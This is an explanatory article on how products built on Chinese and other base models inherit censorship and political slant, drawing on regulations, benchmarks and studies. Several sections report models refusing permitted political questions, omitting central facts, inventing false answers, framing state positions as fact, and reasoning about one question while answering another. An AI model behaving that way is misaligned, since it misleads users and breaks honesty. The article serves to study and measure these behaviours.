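# How AI products inherit political values and censorship from the models they are built on

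## How AI products are built on other companies' models

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, choosing at each step a likely continuation of everything before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Few companies can afford to train a strong model from nothing. A firm that wants to sell a chatbot, a translation tool or a coding assistant therefore usually starts from a model that another firm, often in another country, has already trained. That upstream model is the base model. (Many engineers keep the term for a model without any chat training. The wider sense, which covers chat-tuned models too, is more useful for following what passes downstream.)

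Before another company builds a product on a base model, the model's developer has chosen the texts it learns from, the questions it declines and the way it describes contested events. Those choices differ between companies and countries. Whether they carry over into the product depends first on how the other company builds it.

### Ways to build on a base model

A downstream developer can reach a base model through a hosted service or through open weights. In a hosted service the model stays on servers that someone else runs, and the developer sends text to it through an application programming interface (API). Open weights are parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. As Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek*, few developers who publish weights also publish their training data and code, so a company can alter such a model freely without being able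 to look up what went into it. Model makers move between the two forms of release. Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, as Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

The simplest way to build on another company's model is wrapping, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The product company passes users' questions to the base model and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally don't see), an interface, and sometimes a search tool that pastes documents into the prompt.

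To fine-tune a model, the developer collects prompts with good answers, often thousands of them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights a little at a time until its answers come closer to the examples. In low-rank adaptation, a cheap and popular variant, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. Either way, the new model starts as a copy of the old one and changes only in response to the examples. If a company fine-tunes on tax questions, the procedure doesn't target the model's answers about Taiwan, though they might change as a side effect.

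In continued pretraining, the developer trains the base model to predict a large body of ordinary text, usually in another language or from a specialised field, the same way the original developer trained it. This can change all the weights, and the model picks up new habits as well as new facts. Japanese companies have often used this method. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 open models that six companies in Japan had built on Alibaba's Qwen or on DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. The companies typically train the base model on Japanese text and commonly fine-tune it afterwards, but they rarely disclose the details of the fine-tuning.

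In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. The teacher's weights are never copied into the student, so API access to the teacher is enough. The student may start from random weights or from a third company's weights, in which case it has two upstream models. These can come from different countries. For example, a student built on an American base model can be trained on a Chinese model's answers, or the reverse.

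### How one question passes through the layers

Suppose a user asks a product built on a Chinese model what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when troops fired on pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square. At least four layers can shape the reply.

A model first learns from its pretraining text. If the base developer removed every account of the shootings from that text, the model has little to draw on except official language. Complete removal is difficult, though. Yu observes in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that the huge internet datasets behind these models include speech that disparages the Chinese Communist Party, and that more varied data makes a model more capable but also more likely to produce output Beijing won't accept.

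Post-training comes next, when the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse. If the training examples respond to questions about 4 June with an apology, the model learns to refuse such questions, and if they give the government's account, it learns to repeat that account. Both kinds of examples change the weights, but facts the model absorbed earlier may remain there even after it has learned not to state them.

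The company that builds the product writes the system prompt. One company might instruct the model to discuss historical events frankly, while another might instruct it to avoid politics altogether. The prompt can loosen or tighten the restrictions set in post-training, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

The last layer is the service filter, software that inspects what the user types and what the model produces. According to Yu, a sensitive word in either one forces users of Chinese chatbots to restart the conversation. The security company Qihoo 360 demonstrated its own keyword mechanism at a product launch in 2023. Companies combine these layers. According to Ito and Takaguchi, a white paper that Baidu published in August 2023 describes data cleaning, control of input vocabulary and management of outputs within one service.

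A developer who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of pretraining and post-training, but not the original company's filter. Some releases include a default system prompt, which the developer can delete. A developer who uses a hosted service gets the same effects of training, plus any filter and hidden instructions the host applies, which the developer cannot inspect or remove. A product's behavior therefore depends on the host as well as the model's origin. For example, a cloud company in Frankfurt that serves a Chinese open-weight model may use its own filter or none.

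A test of DeepSeek's app is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's weights. In early 2024, Yu tried to separate the two by putting seven statements about political attitudes and several open questions to four Chinese models on Hugging Face, the American platform where developers publish models. Yu also put the same questions to three of them on Chinese sites. When asked whether people should escape punishment for mocking national leaders, Alibaba's model on Hugging Face answered that free speech is a fundamental right. On a Chinese platform, its answer was that it depends on the type of regime. DeepSeek's answers were close to the Party's positions in both places. The fourth model, Yi, which Yu could test only on Hugging Face, showed no sign of censorship.

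Yu suggests keyword filters as one cause of the differences, but that seems doubtful for the Alibaba case, because a keyword filter blocks text and doesn't write a fluent alternative. Another model version or a hidden system prompt would explain the change better. Chance might too, since Alibaba's model sometimes gave opposite answers when Yu repeated a question. The models are also several generations old, but the DeepSeek and Yi results still suggest that published weights from Chinese companies did not all behave alike.

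### Refusal, omission, falsehood and state framing

A model can fail in several ways to inform someone who asks about 1989, and censorship researchers don't all measure the same one.

- **Refusal** declines or deflects the question: the model apologises, or proposes another subject.
- **Omission** gives an answer that is accurate as far as it goes and lacks the central fact. The model describes the students' demands and the occupation of the square, and stops before the army arrives.
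- **False statement** asserts something untrue, for instance that nobody died.
- **State framing** engages with the question but presents a government's position as fact, or leaves out what contradicts it. The model explains that the authorities took decisive measures against turmoil and so preserved stability.

The categories overlap, since leaving out contrary evidence is one way to produce state framing. Real systems also mix them. Ito and Takaguchi summarise press reports that Baidu's Ernie Bot, first released in 2023, deflected, claimed not to know, suggested a new topic, cited official statements, or refused and forcibly ended the conversation. Citing official statements is state framing. The other behaviours are refusals, and the forced ending probably came from a filter.

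Refusals are easier to count than omissions or state framing. In their tests, Ito and Takaguchi searched 7,500 answers for set phrases, counting wording such as "I cannot answer" as a rejection and openings like "As an AI language model" as a reservation. This method is easy to apply and repeat, but it counts a fluent recital of the official line as a normal answer and flags harmless disclaimers. To find omissions, a researcher needs a list of facts that a full answer would contain. To find state framing, a person or another model has to judge the text, and that judge has leanings too. Refusal counts alone therefore can't show whether a derivative model that refuses less than its base has become more open or now gives the official account where the base refused.

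### What Chinese rules require of model output

Developers everywhere train models to refuse some things, but China is unusual in having detailed public rules on political output. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Chinese Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop the output and correct the model through further training.

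The working detail came in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. Providers must filter their training data and may not use information that China blocks online, a condition that, as Ito and Takaguchi note, excludes Wikipedia. Then they test the model against banks of questions:

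| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers, across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | 90 per cent of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | refuses at most 5 per cent |

To pass the refusal tests, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions from one set and no more than 15 of 300 from the other. The second set, which the model should answer, covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every question about China would fail. Under the content test, the model's answers also must not harm the image of the state. Models will therefore probably adopt the state's framing on milder questions and refuse sharper ones.

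The document defines "model-generated content" as what the model puts out directly, before any other processing. The 90 per cent mark therefore applies to the raw model, and a provider cannot reach it by filtering the output afterwards. The provider has to train the model to meet it, which changes the weights that companies downstream build on. The provider should also keep a library of some 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

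The tests do not account for everything Chinese models decline to discuss. In August 2024 a state standards institute and Fudan University released 2,100 practice questions, 700 of them on socialist core values. One is about how to criticise the system without directly disparaging Party leaders. Ito and Takaguchi found no questions that name Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, and none about Tiananmen, and they infer that companies must also train on other material. Companies may also restrict their models for fear of commercial losses. Ito and Takaguchi report that iFlytek's shares fell by nearly 10 per cent in October 2023 after its model described Mao as narrow-minded and intolerant.

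*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has since adopted most of the 2024 text. Numbered GB/T 45654-2025, it has been in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the same question counts, pass marks and definition of raw output. It is a recommended standard, and the 95 and 5 per cent refusal rates now appear in an appendix "for reference", while the 90 per cent mark remains in the main text. Its data requirements no longer include the ban on training with blocked information. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

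The Interim Measures still apply. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) cites them as the basis for filing in its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). It reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps and functions that call a filed model.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The duty to file covers those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A German firm that downloads Qwen and serves German customers has no duty to uphold socialist core values, and the rules don't require Alibaba to publish abroad the same weights it uses at home. But preparing separate weights costs money, so a developer that has trained one model to pass the tests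 has an obvious reason to release that one. Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, describes the released models as having "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves". Webster mentions this in passing as one reason Beijing tolerates open releases, and gives no measurements.

### How widely developers build on Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen is now the most common starting point among open models. In its summer 2026 count, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face found 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as derive from all of Meta's models. Google came second with 82,506. Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day. The platform's next report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, appeared on 30 November. It puts the total above 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) on the Chinese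 news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The platform holds a little over three million public models, so about one in eighteen derives from Qwen.

Chinese developers as a group moved ahead of American ones in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face in September of that year were built on Chinese models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from the site and American developers for 15.8 per cent. According to Long (龙), in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share at 41 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models by region, shows Chinese models passing American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and leading by more than 400 million in March 2026.

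These numbers show that building on Chinese weights is normal, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people use the results. One user may download a model many times, and automated systems download constantly. A large share of the derivatives are probably hobby projects or quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and involve no further training. The counts also miss some use, because anyone can run open weights on their own hardware and, as Meinhardt and colleagues stress, no central source records where they end up. Ito and Takaguchi had to exclude from their Japanese tally companies that had put Qwen or DeepSeek into internal systems without publishing the resulting model.

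## Censorship measured in Chinese base models

Pan and Xu, two scholars of Chinese politics, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They published the results in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* in the journal PNAS Nexus in February 2026.

### Refusals and inaccurate answers on 145 questions

The questions cover events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. The four Chinese models were the 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The five American models were Llama 2, an "uncensored" variant of it, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pan and Xu ran 100 conversations with nearly every model, shuffling the questions each time.

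When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

They then counted answers that left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test about 22 per cent of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed about 8 per cent of the time, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. BaiChuan's rate probably understates its inaccuracy, because the model refused three fifths of the questions, presumably the hardest ones, and refusals evidently didn't count as inaccurate.

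The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. One Chinese model replied that no official information in China identifies Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, and added that China is a country ruled by law. Some left out the central fact. An answer on internet censorship praised the government for keeping the internet clean and never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others were invented, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

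The model might have invented the answer because its training data contained little about Liu. A company building on the model needs to know whether that is the cause. Further training may get the model to state a fact it had learned but left out of its answers, but if it never learned the fact, someone has to supply it.

Pan and Xu suspect that China's rules on generative AI explain why the Chinese models refuse more often than the American ones, and they tested some other explanations. Models refused more in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored Chinese training text is not the main cause. The Chinese models also refused much less often on the 30 of the 145 questions that concern subjects people in China can look up on Baidu. If weaker engineering or a different market were the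 main cause, they should have refused these milder questions too.

Neither test shows that regulation is the cause. Pan and Xu acknowledge this, since they compared different models at one point in time and ran no experiment. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the set that predates the rules of August 2023, refused least. That fits their suspicion that regulation plays a role, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and it is a single case. Whether products inherit the behaviour depends less on its cause than on whether it is in the weights. The study can't settle that either, because Pan and Xu accessed the models through APIs, where a host can add its own filter.

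The models are also old now. Three of the four Chinese ones date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced all four.

### Current models refuse less and endorse more

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of open-ended questions to current Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse but often endorse the official position, and some are openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Counting refusals would therefore give most current Chinese models a good score, even if they endorse the official position on topics such as Xinjiang.

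Counting refusals can miss much of a model's censorship. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI put the same 145 questions in Chinese to a current model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects, or 87 per cent, to be censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), on the news site anoni.net, reports this result and a test by a second company, Hirundo. Hirundo used 500 questions of its own and judged that 46.6 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, contained censorship, bias or propaganda.

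The gap between Interpretic's 87 per cent and DeepSeek's 36 per cent doesn't show that Qwen is more than twice as censored, because Interpretic's judge looked for censorship of any kind, while the older figure covers refusals only. Interpretic also hasn't named the judge model or reported any checks by hand. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen with less censorship, so both benefit from a high figure for the original. By the start of November, no outside group had repeated either test. Still, the results are broadly consistent with a September 2026 benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

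On 2 October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) described new research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and had "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The research may be Hirundo's, but this is unconfirmed. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Hirundo found censorship, political bias or propaganda in close to nine in ten of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive geopolitical topics. That model denied that forced labour camps for Uyghurs exist and deflected questions about Tiananmen Square.

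The rates for two Qwen models differ widely, from nine in ten for one to under half for the other. Differences in the questions asked might explain some of the gap. Alibaba may also have put less political training into a model meant for writing code. Either way, a company that wants to know what it is building on needs results for the exact model it downloads.

### Party messages in answers about other countries

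All these tests are about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, gives a reason to doubt that European users of a tutor or research assistant will seldom touch on such subjects, as the company building it might reasonably hope.

In April 2026 CEIAS tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. It asked them the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, including Taiwan, on topics ranging from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and political opposition. CEIAS accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The American model Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it stayed on the country in question, 2 if material about China displaced much of the answer,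 and 3 if it barely dealt with the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

On politically sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi's answers and about a quarter of DeepSeek's turned to Party messaging. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi's answer began with Australia's commitment to peace and moved within a sentence to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The results depended on the topic, not on whether the country was a friend or a rival of Beijing. Party messaging often appeared in answers about opposition, minorities or the international order, but not in answers about food, geography or education. Outside the Taiwan questions, which CEIAS analysed separately, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (a little under one in ten) scored 2 or 3, and about two thirds of those 551 were complete diversions.

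Qwen and GLM failed far less often, except on territorial questions that touch the Party's core interests, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, where all four models did badly. On questions about a country's policy on Taiwan, Qwen failed in 86 per cent of cases, DeepSeek in 81, Kimi in 75 and GLM in 42. The models did even worse on questions about Taiwan itself. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

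CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's rules, which require developers to show that their models handle political topics acceptably. This is plausible, since a model trained on thousands of approved answers about human rights in China could easily learn to answer the same way about human rights in Estonia. But CEIAS didn't test this explanation, and it asked each question only once in each language. OpenRouter's hosts may also add system prompts or serve altered versions, so the results show what an OpenRouter customer gets, which may differ from what the published weights produce. An independent host would have little reason to add praise of the Party, but some requests may have gone to the developers' own servers.

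### How the language of the question changes the answer

CEIAS repeated the whole experiment in Mandarin. The table shows how often the answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average of the four | 24% | 59% |

GLM-5 should worry downstream developers most. A company that tested it only in English would find almost no diverted answers, but its Chinese-speaking customers would get them most of the time on these topics. GLM-5's results differ much more between the two languages than they do from any other model's results in English. This seems to conflict with Pan and Xu's finding that language matters less than where a model comes from. However, their finding concerns refusals in older models, while CEIAS graded framing.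 Models may well transfer refusals from one language to another more readily than slogans.

The US government's figures also show a difference between languages. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers align with. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7 per cent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier evaluation, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American reference models. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could be very small.

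CAISI's latest censorship scores appear to be those for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covered cyber capabilities.

Not every test finds more censorship in Chinese. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tried over 100 prompts on the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots and got almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. In China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, researchers asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China is a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely, though this result comes from one question to one model.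 Most of the broader tests do find more censorship in Chinese, but the size of the difference varies so much that a developer can't infer it from another company's model.

### What DeepSeek's reasoning contains and its answers omit

DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek's API returns both texts, so researchers could look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles censored in China.

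R1 gave no answer on only 12 topics: the API returned an error for four and an empty reply for eight. On another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, R1 answered without using any of the words that name the topic, although it had used at least one of them in its reasoning. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The rate was highest for law enforcement, politics and history, and zero for technology and the environment.

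So R1 can reason about one question and then answer a different one. This is weaker evidence that R1 has learned the facts it leaves out, because the words Qiu and colleagues counted come from the question itself. A model can repeat the name of a protest in its reasoning without having learned what happened.

A second test compared R1's answers with text that DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, produced when given R1's reasoning. The test treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have given. For topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's text but not in R1's answer 52 times. For general topics, the same happened with "government" 66 times. R1's answers to the general topics also used more words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

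This comparison is flawed. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "core", which someone might use when reviewing a text. V3's prompt was a page of reasoning, and V3 may simply have reviewed that text. V3 also comes from DeepSeek and has its own political training, so it is a poor stand-in for an uncensored model.

Qwen3 provides better evidence of a learned rule. CEIAS reports that the China Media Project drew out the model's internal instructions to itself. For questions about China, these included keeping the answer positive and avoiding any critical statement, while for the United States, Kenya and Belgium the instructions were to be neutral and objective. Ignorance about China wouldn't produce that difference. Alibaba probably trained the model to treat China differently, either deliberately or through the examples it chose.

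### Service filters and the weights

Filters that run outside the model produce much of the censorship that users see in Chinese chatbots. When RSF asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several names appeared, and then the whole text vanished as the bot began to write "Liu". A model can't delete words it has already sent, so a filter must have removed the text.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues at the 2026 NDSS security conference, showed where such filters act. In March 2025 the researchers typed 80 sensitive questions into five Chinese chatbots in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server to see text that the server had sent but the web page had hidden. When they asked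 Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning.

All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and some answers while the model was writing or afterwards. Three also blocked after searching the web. Four blocked the same questions on every attempt, as a fixed list of words would. Blocks on answers varied between attempts. Of the 349 questions that triggered one, only 29 did so on all five attempts, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain a forbidden phrase.

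The next table compares this blocking with refusals that the model itself wrote. Ablove and colleagues counted the latter only in passing.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, English | Questions blocked at least once, simplified Chinese | Refusals by the model, out of 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | none reported |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 36 |
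| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 2 |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 11 |

On DeepSeek's service, the filter blocked a response 230 times and the model refused 36 times. A company that downloads the weights would therefore avoid most of the overt censorship in this test. But the weights may censor more than these counts show. In nearly four in ten of DeepSeek's blocks, the filter acted before the server had sent any of an answer, so the test can't show how the model would have answered. The services also had web search switched on, which gives the model facts it might not state otherwise. And the method counts an answer that uses the state's framing as normal. Asked in Chinese why Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen said in one of five attempts that he hadn't been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it mentioned the dismissal and reports of an affair.

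Tests of published weights show that the weights themselves carry censorship. In R1dacted, a 2025 study, Naseh and colleagues found censorship in R1 when they ran it on their own machines. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the open-weight Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found them broadly censored on topics critical of China. The censorship was strongest in Chinese, weaker in English and patchy in Finnish. SpeechMap also got many API errors from Qwen-Max, which Alibaba offers only as a service, and interpreted them as a further layer of filtering.

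### Keyword counts, judges and control questions

The results above depend heavily on how the researchers measured refusals and inaccuracy. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was within 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This test agreed with human and model evaluations more than 90 per cent of the time, and anyone can repeat it. Their measure of inaccuracy agreed with human judgements 83 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish DeepSeek, at 22 per cent inaccuracy, from the other models, but not BaiChuan, at 8 per cent, from a GPT model at 6 or 10 per cent.

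Researchers increasingly use a language model to judge framing, and the choice of judge can affect the ranking. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a test posted on the forum LessWrong, found OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the least biased model, and its author points out that the judge was closely related to that model. CEIAS, which uses Claude as the judge, runs less of this risk because recognising that an answer about Estonia has turned into one about China takes little political judgement. But the CEIAS scale has no grade for a refusal and doesn't count factual errors, so a false answer that stays on Estonia gets 0, the best score.

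Refusals also make it harder to rank models by their slant. Ozerov places answers on a scale from −1 to +1 and lets readers count a refusal as neutral, as fully pro-China, or not at all. DeepSeek refuses so often that its rank must depend on that choice more than most models' ranks do. The results also sometimes changed substantially when Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, and the models then reasoned more about what the tester expected. Telling a model that it was working inside an American company generally made it less favourable to China. Many products include a system prompt of that sort for ordinary business reasons, so they may show less slant than the bare model.

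Measured censorship rates depend largely on the choice of questions. Questions about subjects that censors are known to suppress will produce high rates by design, and those rates don't measure how often an ordinary user meets censorship. But ordinary questions can be censored too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

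Control questions should show whether political sensitivity explains the difference in a model's answers. Pan and Xu's 30 milder questions are also about China, so they help rule out the possibility that a model is simply bad at Chinese subjects. Qiu and colleagues used 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, and R1's answers never dropped the topic. Twenty topics are too few to be strong evidence, because even if R1 dropped control topics as often as sensitive ones, it would have about a one in ten chance of dropping none of them. CEIAS has the best design because it keeps the wording and changes only the country. Only this design could show that the topic, rather than the country, was triggering the Party messaging.

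Chinese developers don't all censor alike. In the LessWrong test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored far lower for bias than MiniMax's M2.7, and the author suggests that Chinese companies have some freedom in how strictly they apply the rules. RSF found that DeepSeek refused most often and did so plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. But a ranking of developers holds only for the questions used to produce it. Qwen looks mild on questions about elections in Kenya, but it did worst on Taiwan among CEIAS's four models. To find out what a derivative has kept, a researcher therefore has to test both the derivative and the exact release it was built on, using the same questions, languages and judge.

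## Political slant measured in American, European and Russian models

Models from outside China also have political leanings. American and European models mostly answer political questions, so their slant shows in how they describe people and events, and counting refusals misses most of it.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and in Chinese. Half the issues concern the United States and come from Chinese news coverage, and the other half concern China and come from American coverage. Each model received 36,000 prompts, which combined the issues with 100 templates and three ways of framing each issue in both languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels had matched human labels well on a sample of 500, then judged whether each text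 was favourable, neutral or critical.

About half to two thirds of the English texts were neutral. The table shows how the rest divided, leaving out a few refusals.

| Model | US issues, favourable | US issues, critical | China issues, favourable | China issues, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 11% | 11% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 21% | 18% | 12% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 19% | 16% | 34% |
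| Qwen-3 | 13% | 19% | 13% | 27% |

On American issues, the American models wrote more favourable texts than critical ones, and the Chinese models did the reverse. On Chinese issues, all four models were mostly critical, and DeepSeek was critical about as often as GPT-4o-mini. Much of this criticism is probably explained by the choice of issues, which came from American news and included cyber-espionage, the fentanyl trade and the treatment of Uyghurs. Any writer would tend to be critical on such topics. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the models with each other, but not for establishing that a model is hostile to China in absolute terms.

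The models differed more from one another when prompted in Chinese. The share of critical texts about American issues rose to 30 per cent for both Chinese models and fell slightly for both American ones. All four models wrote more favourably about Chinese issues. Overall, the prompt's language changed the mix of favourable and critical texts slightly more than the developer's country did. Lim and Röttger treat the differences between countries as descriptive, because they couldn't separate the effect of a model's origin from other influences, such as its pretraining and post-training data.

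### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia, Israel and the Gulf to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they then showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The opening question ("Tell me about Edward Snowden") does not reveal that the test is about ideology, so the answers should resemble what an ordinary user gets.

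The researchers tagged each person with the causes they support or oppose, which let them compare models cause by cause. Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights more favourably than the other models did, and people associated with nationalisation and Marxism less favourably. Russian models rated people associated with nationalisation and Marxism, and with anti-imperialism, relatively well. The largest contrast was between the Arabic models and all the others.

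Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people who support progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well internationally.

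Each model rated its own descriptions, so the scores reflect both how favorably it writes about people and how favorably it rates such texts. A model that rates most texts as positive would score high even if its descriptions were neutral. The researchers partly correct for this by comparing causes within each group of models.

They also classified models by the company that released them, and at least two of the 19 are built on a model from another country. Silma, which they count as Saudi, is based on Google's Gemma, according to its developer, SILMA AI. Vikhr Nemo, which they count as Russian, is derived from the French company Mistral's Nemo model, according to *Vikhr Nemo 12B Instruct R 21 09 24 4Bit GPTQ*, the Hugging Face user qilowoq's page for a compressed copy. The test included only three Russian models, so the "Russian" average partly reflects a French model that Russian developers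 modified.

Silma, which is built on Google's Gemma, suggests that a derivative can lose the slant of its base. On Buyl and colleagues' map of ideologies, Silma sits at the conservative and nationalist extreme, while Google's Gemini sits near the progressive one. If Gemma leans the way Gemini does, Silma's developers must have changed its slant a great deal. But the researchers didn't test Gemma, and Google may have trained it differently from Gemini. They tested other Mistral models but not Nemo, which Vikhr is built on, so Vikhr can't be compared directly with its base either.

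### Models that don't favour their maker's country

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found a clear exception to the idea that every model sides with its own government, which the title of Buyl and colleagues' paper might suggest. The researchers, from Russian institutes, wrote a neutral summary and two opposing national views for each of 109 historical events. They then asked four models which view was correct, allowing "both" and "neither" as answers.

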